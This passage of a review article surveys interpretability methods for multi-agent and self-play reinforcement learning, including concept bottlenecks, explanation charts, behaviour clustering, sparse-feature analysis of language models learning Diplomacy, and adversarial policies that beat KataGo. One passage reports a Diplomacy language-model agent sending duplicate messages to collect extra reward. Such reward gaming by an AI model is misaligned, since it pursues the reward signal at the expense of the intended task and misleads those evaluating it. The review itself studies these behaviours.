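| Simulation, three against three | 16% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, five against five | 31% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, two against two | 35% | 25% | 95% |

In simulation, the concept policy did much better than the ordinary one, but it had also been given correct answers that the ordinary policy was not given. The comparison therefore shows that the extra teaching helped, but it does not show that interpretability itself improves play.

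The test on real robots gives better evidence of the design's value. The concept policy had trained only in simulation and did badly until the researchers used a motion-capture system to correct its estimates during play. Correcting just the attackers' positions and directions raised the win rate to 80%, while correcting only the other three concepts left it at 20%. The network's way of choosing actions therefore carried over to the real robots fairly well, but its estimates of where the attackers were did not. These figures come from only 20 games per policy, and the 95% win rate required constant outside help. The ordinary policy had learned to drive in circles while tagging continuously, regardless of what the attackers did.

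Overwriting the estimates also showed how the defenders worked together. The defenders won less often when the researchers made both pursue the same attacker than when each chose its own target. When the researchers fixed the attackers' estimated strategy as "left" or "right", the whole team shifted to that side.

A strict bottleneck works only if the list of concepts contains everything the agent needs. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore tried a looser version with three named concepts and an extra channel for other information. It won only 51% of the two-against-two games in simulation and 10% with the real robots. When the researchers corrected its concepts during the real-robot games, it won none. They could not correct the positions and directions, because these were no longer among the named concepts.

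### Concepts that the agents learn

More recent methods let the agents learn their own concepts, so nobody has to write a list. Ge, Zhu and Chen (2025), in *Concept Learning for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built concepts into the part of training that splits a team's value among its members. Their method, CMQ, calculates the team's value as

$$Q_{\text{team}} = \sum_k \alpha_k \big[\,p_k Q_k^{+} + (1-p_k)\,Q_k^{-}\,\big] + f(s).$$

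Here $p_k$ is the estimated probability that concept $k$ is active. $Q_k^{+}$ and $Q_k^{-}$ combine the agents' individual values for when the concept is active and inactive, respectively. The weight $\alpha_k$ and the term $f(s)$ depend on the state of the game. If $p_k$ is 0.9, $Q_k^{+}$ is 10 and $Q_k^{-}$ is 0, the concept contributes 9 before weighting. A person who knew the concept was inactive could set $p_k$ to 0.

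Ge and colleagues trained teams jointly on a foraging task and on small StarCraft II battles, in which each agent controls one unit. In the hardest battles, CMQ's average win rate was nearly 20% higher than that of the best earlier methods. The evidence that people can understand its concepts is much weaker. The researchers showed one randomly chosen concept from one battle, which assigned a high contribution to a unit under attack and a negative contribution after the unit died. They also showed that the concepts' activations form clusters, but clustering alone does not show what each cluster means.

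Ge and colleagues suggest that experts could correct CMQ's concepts, but an expert cannot tell whether an unnamed concept is wrong. Corrections made after training would also not change what any agent does, because the concepts are in the network that combines the agents' values, and by then each agent acts on its own values without that network. The corrections would change only the estimate of the team's value.

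*Escaping Local Views* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the concepts inside each agent. In its method, ELV, an agent turns its past observations and actions into several concepts and uses them to estimate the value of its next actions. One set of weights reflects how relevant each concept is to the whole situation, and another reflects how that concept combines with teammates' concepts. The agents trained jointly with QMIX, which combines their individual values through a learned network rather than adding them.

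ELV outperformed ordinary QMIX on foraging and StarCraft battles, and won more than 90% of the time in one of the hardest battles. Its concepts may not be the only reason for this. ELV also rewards agents for reaching situations where they predict the next concepts badly, and without this reward they got stuck in poor strategies in that same battle. The weights also depend on every agent's concepts during play as well as training, so agents receive information about their teammates that ordinary QMIX agents lack.

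To interpret the concepts after training, Sun and colleagues measured which parts of an agent's observation each one helped to reconstruct. One concept matched a particular enemy unit and became much more active as the team began a counter-attack. The researchers also used the weights between concepts to estimate how much each agent depended on its teammates. In one game, when one agent chased an enemy and another supported it from a distance, the second agent's dependence on the first rose to 0.541, only slightly above the 0.5 of an even split between two teammates. Nobody altered the weight to test whether this would change the supporting agent's behaviour.

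### Charts and answers in plain language

People who supervise robots may need to know who will do what, rather than what the networks compute. In *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) generated explanations of this kind from recorded behaviour. They used teams trained jointly with Shared Experience Actor-Critic, in which agents learn from one another's experience as well as their own.

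In their main example, a drone and two ground robots carry out a rescue mission. The drone needs a ground robot's help to rescue a victim, and removing an obstacle takes both ground robots. Any robot can put out a fire. The method summarises the team's behaviour in four steps:

1. Describe each robot's situation by yes-or-no features chosen by the user, such as whether it has detected the victim.
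2. Count how often the team moves from each combined situation to each other one, and turn the counts into probabilities.
3. Find the most probable route from the start of the mission to its end.
4. List which robots completed each task along that route, and in what order.

The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps. A route with steps of 0.7 and 0.7 has a probability of 0.49, so the method selects it over one with steps of 0.9 and 0.5, which has a probability of 0.45. For the rescue team, the method reduced 63 situations and 577 transitions to a small chart, in which the drone and one ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and the drone puts out the fire. Even the most probable route may be uncommon. If it has seven steps with a probability of 0.8 each, the team follows it in only 21% of missions.

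The system also answers questions about when agents do something, why they do not do it in a given situation, and what they do under given conditions. For example, to explain when the drone rescues the victim, the system collects the situations in which this happens and finds the shortest logical description that separates them from the rest.

Boggess and colleagues first adapted a method designed for single agents. It produced the explanation that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and a particular ground robot does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. This leaves out the partner that the drone needs. The improved version considers only the agents and features relevant to the task, and its explanation is that the drone and one of the ground robots must both detect the victim. With four rescue robots, the improved version took 31 milliseconds, while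 the adapted method had found no explanation after an hour. With 19 warehouse robots, the improved version took about four seconds.

The researchers had specified for the method which tasks require which partners, so the improved answers do not show that it discovered the cooperation. The same filter could remove evidence of team coordination that nobody had anticipated.

In a study with 116 people, participants were asked what the robots would do according to the explanation. On average, they got 1.8 of two questions right with the charts and 0.9 with animations of the same behaviour. They got 5.2 of six questions right with the improved answers and 2.3 with those of the adapted method. The study therefore shows that people could understand and apply the explanations, but not that they could predict what the robots would do in new missions.

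### Extracting logical rules

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) search for a short set of rules that reproduces an agent's recorded choices. People supply the terms the rules can use, such as the direction and distance of a shelf. One rule is that a warehouse robot moves forward if it is carrying nothing and a wanted shelf is at most one cell to the north.

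The researchers applied this to two teams whose members were trained together using MAPPO. In one task, two robots delivered shelves in a small warehouse. In the other, two agents had to stay near a goal and keep away an adversary that was also learning.

To check the rules, they calculated how often the rules would have produced an action when the agent took it. In the warehouse, this match rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30%, so the final rules did not account for most of the robots' behaviour. The rules described loading a shelf much better than moving around, probably because there are many equivalent ways to reach the same place. The measure can also make rules look better than they are, because it ignores cases where they produce an action that the agent did not take, so a rule to move forward in every situation would score 100% for that action.

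The rules can also be used to compare teammates. For a given situation, let $R_1$ and $R_2$ be the sets of actions that two agents' rules allow. The distance between them is

$$1 - \frac{|R_1 \cap R_2|}{|R_1 \cup R_2|}.$$

If one agent's rules allow only "left" and the other's allow "left" or "up", the distance between them is 0.5. In the warehouse, the two robots' rules became more alike during training for most actions. In the goal-defence task, the two defenders' rules differed from each other almost as much as from the adversary's. Veronese and colleagues suggest that the defenders had divided the work, with each covering a different landmark. An account of only one agent would miss this kind of pattern, but the rules may also differ because they describe each agent incompletely. Testing whether two copies of the same defender play worse together than the original pair would help to distinguish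 these explanations.

When the researchers randomly changed the details that the warehouse rules used, changing the other robot's position reduced the match between the rules and the robots' behaviour the least. The robots may therefore have worked mostly independently, or the rules may have failed to capture how they coordinated.

### Building interpretable agents or explaining trained ones

The case for building interpretability into agents is strongest when people must be able to correct them. In a strict concept bottleneck, the policy has to use the displayed estimates, whereas a probe may find information that the network ignores. With the tag-playing robots, the researchers could locate the fault and restore good play without retraining. Sun and colleagues add that post-hoc explanations are only approximations and can be wrong or require a lot of computation.

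Poupart and colleagues argue that post-hoc methods scale better, can be used on agents that would be very expensive to retrain, and can reveal behaviour that nobody thought to include in a list of concepts. For example, *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes sparse features applied to language models as they learned Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. The analysis revealed patterns of role-playing, degenerate text and switches between languages.

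Poupart and colleagues distinguish these methods from extracting a simpler model, such as a decision tree, which they say struggles to reproduce large, complex policies. The poor match of the warehouse rules supports this claim, even though the warehouse was small. They acknowledge that post-hoc methods can produce convincing illusions and often have little predictive power. Many of their proposals for teams, such as steering agents to be more cooperative, have not yet been tested.

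Researchers have mostly tested the two approaches in different settings. The concept-bottleneck studies used small teams, not leagues on the scale of AlphaStar's. In some tasks people could list the important concepts, and in others the agents learned unnamed ones. If a team has already trained at AlphaStar's scale, researchers can only use post-hoc methods unless they retrain it. Agents with a strict bottleneck could still help improve those methods, because researchers know which concepts such an agent uses. Researchers could hide the labels, apply a post-hoc method to the network, and check whether it finds the right concepts.

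## Explaining how behaviour changes during training

Most explanations of trained agents describe the finished policy. They seldom show which earlier behaviours an agent abandoned, or why training led to this policy rather than another. Probes on saved copies of AlphaZero can show when chess concepts appeared during training, but only concepts that people have already named. The usual record of training, a curve of reward over time, shows even less about what the agents are doing.

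### What reward curves leave out

In self-play, an agent and its opponent change together, so an agent that wins half its games may be improving quickly or not at all. Baker and colleagues discuss this problem for agents playing hide-and-seek. Elo ratings can show that an agent has improved on its earlier versions, but not whether it found a new strategy or got better at an old one. Statistics about objects are more informative. As the hiders learned to build shelters, for example, they moved and locked many more boxes before the seekers could move. But researchers have to think of each statistic, and the distance a box travels does not show where it went.

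Agents can also earn similar rewards with different strategies. In *Beyond Rewards*, Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) trained three agents that earned rewards by climbing any of three hills, all equally far from the start. In two of the 50 training runs, the agents finished with similar total rewards but had settled on different hills.

### Grouping short stretches of play

Jaderberg and colleagues looked for recurring behaviour in Capture the Flag without listing the tactics in advance:

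1. They cut games into two-second segments and described each by features such as the agent's distance from the bases, the state of the flags and whether a teammate was in view.
2. They trained one network to compress each segment into a short list of numbers, and another to reconstruct the segment from that list.
3. They sorted the compressed segments into 32 groups of similar play.
4. They counted how often each group occurred at different stages of training.

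Several groups of behaviours matched tactics that people use. Early in the 450,000 training games, the agents learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear. Following a teammate who was carrying the flag became very common midway through training and then mostly disappeared. Defending the home base became more common again towards the end.

The agents' evolved internal rewards may explain the late defence. By then, the penalty for letting opponents capture a flag had doubled, which made defending more worthwhile. But the opponents had also changed, and stronger attackers could have made defence more useful and so favoured agents with a larger penalty. Repeating the second half of training with the penalty held at its earlier value would help separate these explanations. It is less clear why the agents stopped following flag carriers.

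The same counts allow comparisons with people. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of play that two players spend in group $i$, the Hellinger distance between them is

$$\sqrt{1 - \sum_i \sqrt{p_i q_i}}.$$

The measure is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the players have no behaviour in common. By this measure, people played most like the agent as it was after 200,000 games, less than halfway through its training.

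### Joint and individual behaviour

Those groups describe one agent at a time. Omidshafiei and colleagues developed MOHBA to also describe the behaviour of all the agents together. It needs only recordings of the game's states and every agent's actions, not rewards, the agents' networks or labels identifying the policy that produced each recording.

For each recording τ, MOHBA computes a joint code $z_\omega$, which describes how the agents behaved together, and an individual code $z_i$ for each agent. A further network tries to reproduce each agent's actions $a_t^i$ from the state $s_t$ and that agent's code. Training maximises the average of

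$$\sum_{t,i} \log \pi_i(a_t^i \mid s_t, z_i) - \beta\Big[\sum_i D\big(q(z_i \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,p(z_i \mid z_\omega)\big) + D\big(q(z_\omega \mid \tau)\,\Vert\,p(z_\omega)\big)\Big].$$

The first term rewards reproducing the actions accurately. $D$ measures how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets the weight of both penalties. The first penalty links the two levels by discouraging individual codes that the joint code does not predict. The second encourages the joint codes to form clusters. Researchers can then plot the codes and watch recordings from each cluster to see what those recordings have in common.

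In one test, two agents could each go to region A or region B, and both earned a reward unless both went to B. Across 50 training runs, MOHBA found three joint clusters, one for each rewarded combination, although each agent on its own had learned to go to either region. In one run, the joint behaviour kept switching between two clusters, and the individual codes showed that only the second agent was changing.

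The game's rewards explain how this could continue. The first agent must have been staying in A, since B is rewarded with only one of the partner's choices. The second agent could therefore switch between A and B without losing reward, and a reward curve would not have shown the change. But this explanation comes from the reward table, which MOHBA never receives.

Omidshafiei and colleagues also applied MOHBA to a simulated cheetah whose front and back limbs were separate agents. It distinguished two gaits with similar back-limb movements but different front-limb movements. They then applied it to a mix of 400 unlabelled hide-and-seek games from four published stages of training, and the clusters corresponded well to the stages that people had identified. Only the hide-and-seek agents came from self-play. The stages were also far apart in training, which made the test easier than finding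 a change nobody had yet identified in a continuous training record.

To check whether the individual codes were useful, the researchers compared MOHBA with a version that had only a joint code. In the hill-climbing task, MOHBA's error in predicting actions was 1.3, compared with 6.9 for the simpler version. The joint clusters were about equally tight, with average distances of 0.17 and 0.18. The individual codes therefore helped predict each agent's actions but made little difference to how well the method grouped whole games.

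### Language models learning Diplomacy

When the agents are language models, much of their behaviour is text that other models can read. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* examines two training runs in full-press Diplomacy, where seven players negotiate by message. Performance improved in one run and stopped improving in the other. The runs had 25 training steps each and produced 6,400 games in total.

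According to Good Start Labs' *Diplomacy RL*, in a run that matches the successful one, the agent always played France against six copies of Grok-4-fast, a different model whose weights stayed fixed. The agent therefore did not train by self-play, and the changes in its behaviour cannot be responses to opponents that were also learning.

Good Start Labs' reward curve is hard to interpret. Average reward rose from 2.20 to 7.01, while the average number of supply centres, the territories that count towards winning, rose only from 3.93 to 4.87. The reward also depended on how long the agent held its gains, and the agent received 0.02 for most messages.

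To find out what had changed, the researchers used a separate model, Gemma 3, with about 262,000 sparse features that others had already trained:

1. They ran the recorded games through Gemma and noted which features were active on the agent's own text.
2. They measured how each feature's activity correlated with the training step.
3. They had a language model describe the features and discard the uninteresting ones.
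4. They had it group similar features into hypotheses, such as that the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

The features come from running Gemma on the games, so they describe what the agent wrote, not the computation that produced it. The researchers also used language models to summarise the games in stages and propose hypotheses from the summaries.

The features showed that the agent increasingly used royal titles, sometimes posing as Napoleon, and issued more ultimatums. It also divided the map into spheres of influence, switched languages and produced garbled text. The summaries showed broader trends, such as growing hostility towards Germany.

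### Do the Diplomacy hypotheses help anyone?

The researchers tested the hypotheses by showing a judge two short excerpts, one from early in training and one from late, and asking which came later. The judge answered with and without a hypothesis. The judges were three language models in one version of the test and 32 volunteers in another.

| | Grouped features | Single features | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
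| Hypotheses that significantly helped language models | 90% | 45% | 21% |
| Hypotheses with which people did better | 7 of 12 | Not tested | 1 of 6 |
| People's average accuracy with a hypothesis | 57% | Not tested | 32% |

Without a hypothesis, people were right 48% of the time, about the same as guessing. So the summaries' hypotheses misled the people who read them, even though three developers of the Diplomacy environment had rated such hypotheses highly. Some of the grouped features also misled people. Volunteers who read that the agent increasingly used foreign languages were right only 20% of the time, because several pairs of excerpts contained no foreign language.

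The results for individual hypotheses are uncertain because the study collected 277 responses for 18 hypotheses, or about 15 each. It also compared every hypothesis with the same 48%, so a hypothesis that happened to have easy excerpts would look helpful.

The test with language models has a different weakness. The researchers chose one excerpt in each pair because it contained the behaviour, so a judge could succeed just by recognising it. But when they chose both excerpts at random, the average improvement for the feature-based hypotheses was similar, at 7 percentage points instead of 8.

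In another test, the researchers added ten of the hypotheses, with examples from the trained agent's games, to the instructions of an untrained model. Its average score rose 14.2%, from 38.20 to 43.65. The paper reports a t-statistic of 2.91 and a p-value of 0.006, but these values are consistent with 20 games per condition, and the paper describes only ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads give a t-statistic of about 2.06 and a p-value just above 0.05. The researchers also didn't compare the hypotheses with other advice or with randomly chosen messages from the trained agent, so the hypotheses themselves may not have caused the improvement.

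In the successful run, a feature linked to the command that ends a phase of the game began to change at step 6, while in the failed run it stayed flat. The two runs' rewards did not diverge until step 9. Learning to use this command may therefore have allowed the successful run to keep improving.

The agent also began to send duplicate messages, which earned it extra reward, and then to write duplicate diary entries, which did not. The reward for messages probably taught it a general habit of repeating itself, but testing this would require another training run without that reward.

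### Diagnosing how a team learns

Khlifi, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL*, tried to explain why some algorithms train teams better than others. They tracked how random each agent's choices were (measured by entropy, as in the study of AlphaZero's openings), how much its policy changed with each update, and how often it used each action.

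MAPPO did worse than MAA2C, a simpler actor-critic algorithm, on a task in which agents work together to collect food. In the one run that Khlifi and colleagues examined closely, the MAPPO agents seemed to settle on a poor policy and keep it for over a million steps. The researchers suggest that the cause is MAPPO's limit on how much a policy can change in one update, but they did not test this by varying the limit.

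They also question an earlier explanation that Q-learning methods fail in a simulated warehouse because rewards there are too rare. The successful agents relied heavily on one action that the Q-learning agents had not learned to exploit. This difference might have caused the failure, but it might also have resulted from it, since robots that have learned to deliver shelves will act differently from robots that have not.

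Their measure of action use also exaggerates differences, because it applies the softmax function to the number of times an agent chose each action. If an agent chooses one action 30 times and another 25 times, the formula gives them shares of 99.3% and 0.7%. An action that seems to dominate may therefore be only slightly more common than the others.

### Herding without a reward for herding

*Unveiling Complex Collective Behaviors from Simple Rewards* (Mi, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated prey that learned alongside predators. When a predator touched a prey, the predator gained 1 point and the prey lost 1. Both received a small penalty for moving. The prey learned to form herds, although nothing rewarded them for staying together.

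The researchers first used a method based on Shapley values to estimate how much each observation affected a prey's movements. The position of the nearest predator had the most influence on how the prey turned. They then retrained the prey without some of the observations. Prey that could not observe which way their neighbours were facing still moved in the same direction as one another, but prey without information about relative positions did not coordinate at all. Retraining is useful because it tests which observations the behaviour needs to develop, not only which ones the finished policy uses.

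To connect individual choices to herding, Mi and colleagues placed an imaginary prey, invisible to the real agents, at every point on the map and recorded how the policy would make it turn. The turning response changed sharply along the lines where the two nearest predators were equally far away. Prey on either side turned in different directions to escape, and they gathered along these lines. When the predators moved, the lines moved too, and the prey followed the lines.

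Prey can form a herd without being attracted to one another, because each seeks the same safe places. This does not explain all the behaviour in the study, since prey also learned to flock when there were no predators. The account explains how the trained policy produces a herd, but not the stages by which the prey learned to herd.

### Why one group's learning changes another's

A full explanation of training in a population would show how a change in one agent led to a change in another. *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026) does this for two groups of very simple agents. On a ring of 64 patches, 448 cooperators produce a resource that they and 192 defectors consume. Crowded patches reduce everyone's reward. Agents cannot change type, and each uses Q-learning to decide only whether to stay, move left or move right.

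The researchers trained the cooperators with defectors that either moved at random or were also learning. They then froze the policies and tested them in different combinations. The table shows how strongly the cooperators clustered, where a value of about 1 means they were spread at random.

| Cooperators trained with | Defectors in the test | Clustering |
|---|---|---|
| Random defectors | Random | 24.7 |
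| Learning defectors | Random | 11.0 |
| Learning defectors | Trained | 7.9 |

The first two rows differ only in how the cooperators trained, so the defectors' learning changed what the cooperators learned. That change accounts for most of the drop from 24.7 to 7.9, and the defectors' behaviour during the test accounts for the rest.

Zhang and Zhao also identified which part of the policy caused the clustering. Cooperators on poor patches moved towards a richer neighbouring patch 71% of the time and away from it 8%. When they replaced the policies with a simplified rule that kept this preference, the clusters remained. When they made both directions equally likely, the clusters disappeared in all 50 test runs.

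These agents choose among three moves using a table of 729 situations, which makes their policies much easier to edit than those of a neural network. But researchers could also freeze and recombine groups of agents in larger systems. In hide-and-seek, they could freeze the seekers before the seekers learn to use ramps, continue training the hiders, and see whether the hiders ever lock the ramps away. The existing account of that arms race is based on the order in which the strategies appeared and what each is good for. In AlphaStar's league, the main agents were weaker without exploiters, but that comparison does not show which attack led to which defence.

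Another approach is to trace a change back to particular experiences. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) does this for single agents by estimating how much each training record made a chosen action more likely. Early in training, the most influential records were those linking the action to a better or worse result than expected, whatever the situation. Later, they came mostly from situations similar to the one in question. In a population, also recording the opponent's identity would let researchers find out whose attacks had taught an agent a particular defence. They would then have to repeat the analysis on that opponent to learn why it had started attacking that way.

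## Explaining why strong agents lose to unusual play

A self-play agent learns only from situations that arise in its own games, so it gets almost no practice in those that good players never allow. Its network still outputs an evaluation and move probabilities in these situations, but training has not corrected them. Leela's forgotten puzzles may be a mild case. In a severe case, an agent that beats every human can lose to an opponent that plays badly but steers the game into unfamiliar positions.

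### Robots that fall over without being touched

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied games between simulated robots that had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. They froze each robot's policy and trained a new opponent to beat it, using only 20 million steps.

In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the new blocker won 86% of the time. The new blocker never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without any contact. The new goalkeepers in a penalty shootout never stood up either. In sumo wrestling, where falling means losing, the new wrestler knelt in the middle of the ring. One of its three opponents fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but the new wrestler did worse than ordinary wrestlers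 against the other two.

To find out why the runner fell, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from it. The blinded runner did worse against the ordinary blocker, which won 78% of games, but beat the new blocker 99% of the time. Seeing the blocker's body was therefore causing the falls.

Gleave and colleagues also examined the 128 activations in the robots' policy networks. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model to the activations from games against a normal opponent, then used it to calculate how likely the activations from other games were. The new opponents produced the least likely activations. But opponents that moved at random produced activations almost as unlikely, and in the running game they won less than 1% of the time. Unusual activations are therefore not enough to make a robot lose. The analysis shows that the network's activations differed from those in normal games,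 but not which part of its computation led to the fall.

### KataGo and the encircled ring

These robots were not especially skilled, so a better player might not have had such weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested this on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and tree search, much as AlphaZero does.

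They trained a new network from random weights by having it play against frozen versions of KataGo, from early and weak ones to the strongest. In its tree search, the new opponent used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. The first opponent they trained won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. It worked only when KataGo used little or no search. The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained another opponent, using about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo. This second opponent also beat KataGo without the added rule:

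| KataGo's search per move | Games | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 visits, and with 10 million it takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware.

The opponent is a poor player. A Go novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. The opponent beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, but amateurs beat the opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues' spinning-top model has few cycles among strong strategies, but this cycle includes players from the strongest almost to the weakest.

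The opponent beats the Go program KataGo in nearly the same way every time. In Go, players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a connected group by filling every empty point next to it. The opponent first places a few stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a connected ring of its own stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the opponent surrounds the ring from outside, then captures all of it. In one game, KataGo could still have saved its ring at any point up to move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found.

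People can use the method too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it by studying the opponent's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always let a human professional win.

### What goes wrong in KataGo's network

For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the opponent captures the ring. Tree search gives limited protection because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. If the capture lies beyond the moves the search examines, the ring still looks safe.

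Wang and colleagues tested this on ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits of search, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But opponents trained against deeper search learned to set the trap earlier. In five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move, it still chose a losing move with 1 billion visits.

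To test whether the ring itself was responsible, the researchers made pairs of positions, one with a complete ring and one with a gap in it, that differed by as little as the colour of one stone. The change made almost no difference to the game, since the same side was winning and the best moves were the same. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

The researchers then compared the network's activations within each pair. KataGo's network had about 40 layers, each with 256 channels, and each channel held one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board, while there was nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same channels stood out when the researchers gave one ring position to both the original network and a version later trained on such positions. They did not stand out in a control pair where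 both rings were already broken.

This shows where the effect of a ring becomes easy to see, but not how the network misjudges it. The channels may not detect rings, and could instead carry the network's estimate of who is winning, which also changes when the ring is broken and when the network is retrained. Their sign depended on whose turn it was, which would fit this explanation. The original and retrained networks also began to differ noticeably at around layer 21, so the error may start before layer 26. The researchers compared only a few pairs, and did not edit the channels to see whether KataGo would judge the ring correctly.

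David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that its network may have learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that this rule may fail for groups that form large rings. The network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points.

### Attempts to defend KataGo

In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original opponent had almost stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained that opponent further against the improved KataGo. It used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

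Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. In one, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest opponent and training the opponent against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant points more directly, and trained it from scratch by self-play. New opponents beat all of them:

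| Defended program | Search per move | New opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 512 visits | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 visits | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 visits | 78% |

All these opponents used rings, but another opponent used a new trick to win 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits. It led KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions stopped KataGo from recapturing.

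The defences made KataGo harder to beat. The opponent that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, and attacking a defended version generally took more training. But that opponent still needed less than 5% of the computing power used for the program it beat.

The transformer's defeats are evidence against Wu's explanation, because its network has no convolutional layers. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely remaining cause. However, a lack of training against rings cannot be the whole explanation. After nine rounds, KataGo had trained against many rings and rarely lost to the opponents it had trained against, yet it still misjudged rings that differed only slightly in size or in the stones inside them. People find all these rings about equally easy to handle. Training the same network on human games and then attacking it would help separate the effect of self-play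 from a more general weakness of neural networks.

### Whether populations help

Tseng and colleagues suggested PSRO as a possible remedy but did not try it in Go. Czempin and Gleave had already tested a simpler population method in two small games in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (2022). They trained one main agent against several opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then froze the main agent and trained a new opponent to beat it.

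In Laser Tag, two players on a grid try to hit each other with a beam. Agents trained by self-play for 25 million steps lost to new opponents that had trained for fewer than 15 million steps on average. When the main agent had trained against 80 opponents, a new opponent had to train almost twice as long to beat it. This protection took a lot of computation, because each of the 80 had trained for as long as the main agent. New opponents that kept training still came out ahead eventually, on average.

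The other game, Simple Push, needed a much smaller population. Training against two opponents made the agent clearly harder to exploit, and training against 16 was no better. Czempin and Gleave suggest that Simple Push has only a few broad strategies, while Laser Tag allows more variety. However, self-play agents in Simple Push became exploitable only after the researchers let the players send each other messages that had no effect on the game. Learning to ignore meaningless messages may be much easier than learning to judge every possible ring in Go.

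### Finding the decisive moments of a game

In the KataGo study, a Go expert found each game's last winning chance by hand. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, automated a similar search. Their method needs only recordings of an agent's games and the results. It trains a model to predict the result from the whole game, and the model's last stage is a weighted sum:

$$\hat{y} = \sum_t w_t f_t$$

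Here $f_t$ summarises time step $t$, taking into account similar moments and similar games, and a large weight $w_t$ marks that step as important.

To test the explanation, the researchers replay a game up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, make the agent act at random during that run, and let it finish normally. If the run takes up a share $p_l$ of the game and the result changes by a share $p_d$ of the largest possible change, the score is

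$$\log p_l - \log p_d.$$

Lower scores are better. If random actions during 5% of a game change the result by half the maximum, the score is about −2.3. If the same change takes 20% of the game, the score is −0.9. EDGE scored better than the alternatives in Pong and in two of the robot games that Gleave and colleagues used.

Guo and colleagues also applied EDGE to a runner facing a blocker that wins by lying down. In the games the runner lost, EDGE identified the steps when the blocker was falling to the ground as the most important. Hiding the blocker from the runner at these steps raised the runner's win rate by 35.3 percentage points, compared with 8.5 to 25.4 points for steps chosen by other methods. This agrees with Gleave and colleagues' finding that the sight of the blocker causes the runner's falls, and adds that this sight matters most while the blocker is going down.

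Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, identify important steps by intervening during play. They train a second network, the mask, to decide at each step whether the agent acts normally or at random. The mask is rewarded for choosing random actions as often as possible while keeping the agent's average reward $\eta$ close to its original value:

$$\min_{\text{mask}} \left|\eta_{\text{masked}} - \eta_{\text{original}}\right|$$

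The important steps are those at which the mask lets the agent act normally. In Pong, for example, the agent can move at random while the ball travels away from it, but not when the ball is about to arrive. Across ten games, masking changed the average reward by a mean of 5.2%.

The researchers then forced agents to act at random at the 10% of steps that each method ranked as most important. The table shows the change in win rate, in percentage points. The third column gives the result for the better of two methods that use the agent's own value estimates.

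| Game | EDGE | Value estimates | StateMask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −63.0 | −36.2 | −84.9 |
| Runner and blocker | −2.6 | −28.9 | −35.9 |
| Connect Four | −33.3 | −26.3 | −35.4 |
| DouDizhu (a card game) | −0.3 | −25.2 | −29.9 |
| StarCraft II | −70.0 | −77.3 | −83.0 |

StateMask did best in every game, although the ranking in StarCraft II is uncertain because the results varied so much between runs. EDGE's result also depends heavily on the setup. In the runner-and-blocker game, Guo and colleagues had measured a drop of 35.1 points for EDGE when they randomised 30 steps.

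Making an agent lose at a decisive moment is much easier than making it win. When Cheng and colleagues retrained agents from the important steps onwards, win rates rose by at most 2.4 points in the games they reported in detail. One reason is that the agent may already play well at an important step, since the mask keeps the agent's own action wherever random play would change the result. The method can also miss steps whose good and bad effects cancel out.

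*RICE* (2024) builds on StateMask by restarting training from a mixture of ordinary starting positions and important ones, so that the agent explores further from these positions. Wu similarly started some of KataGo's training games with a ring already on the board, but he had to know about the rings beforehand.

### Tracing a team's failure to its source

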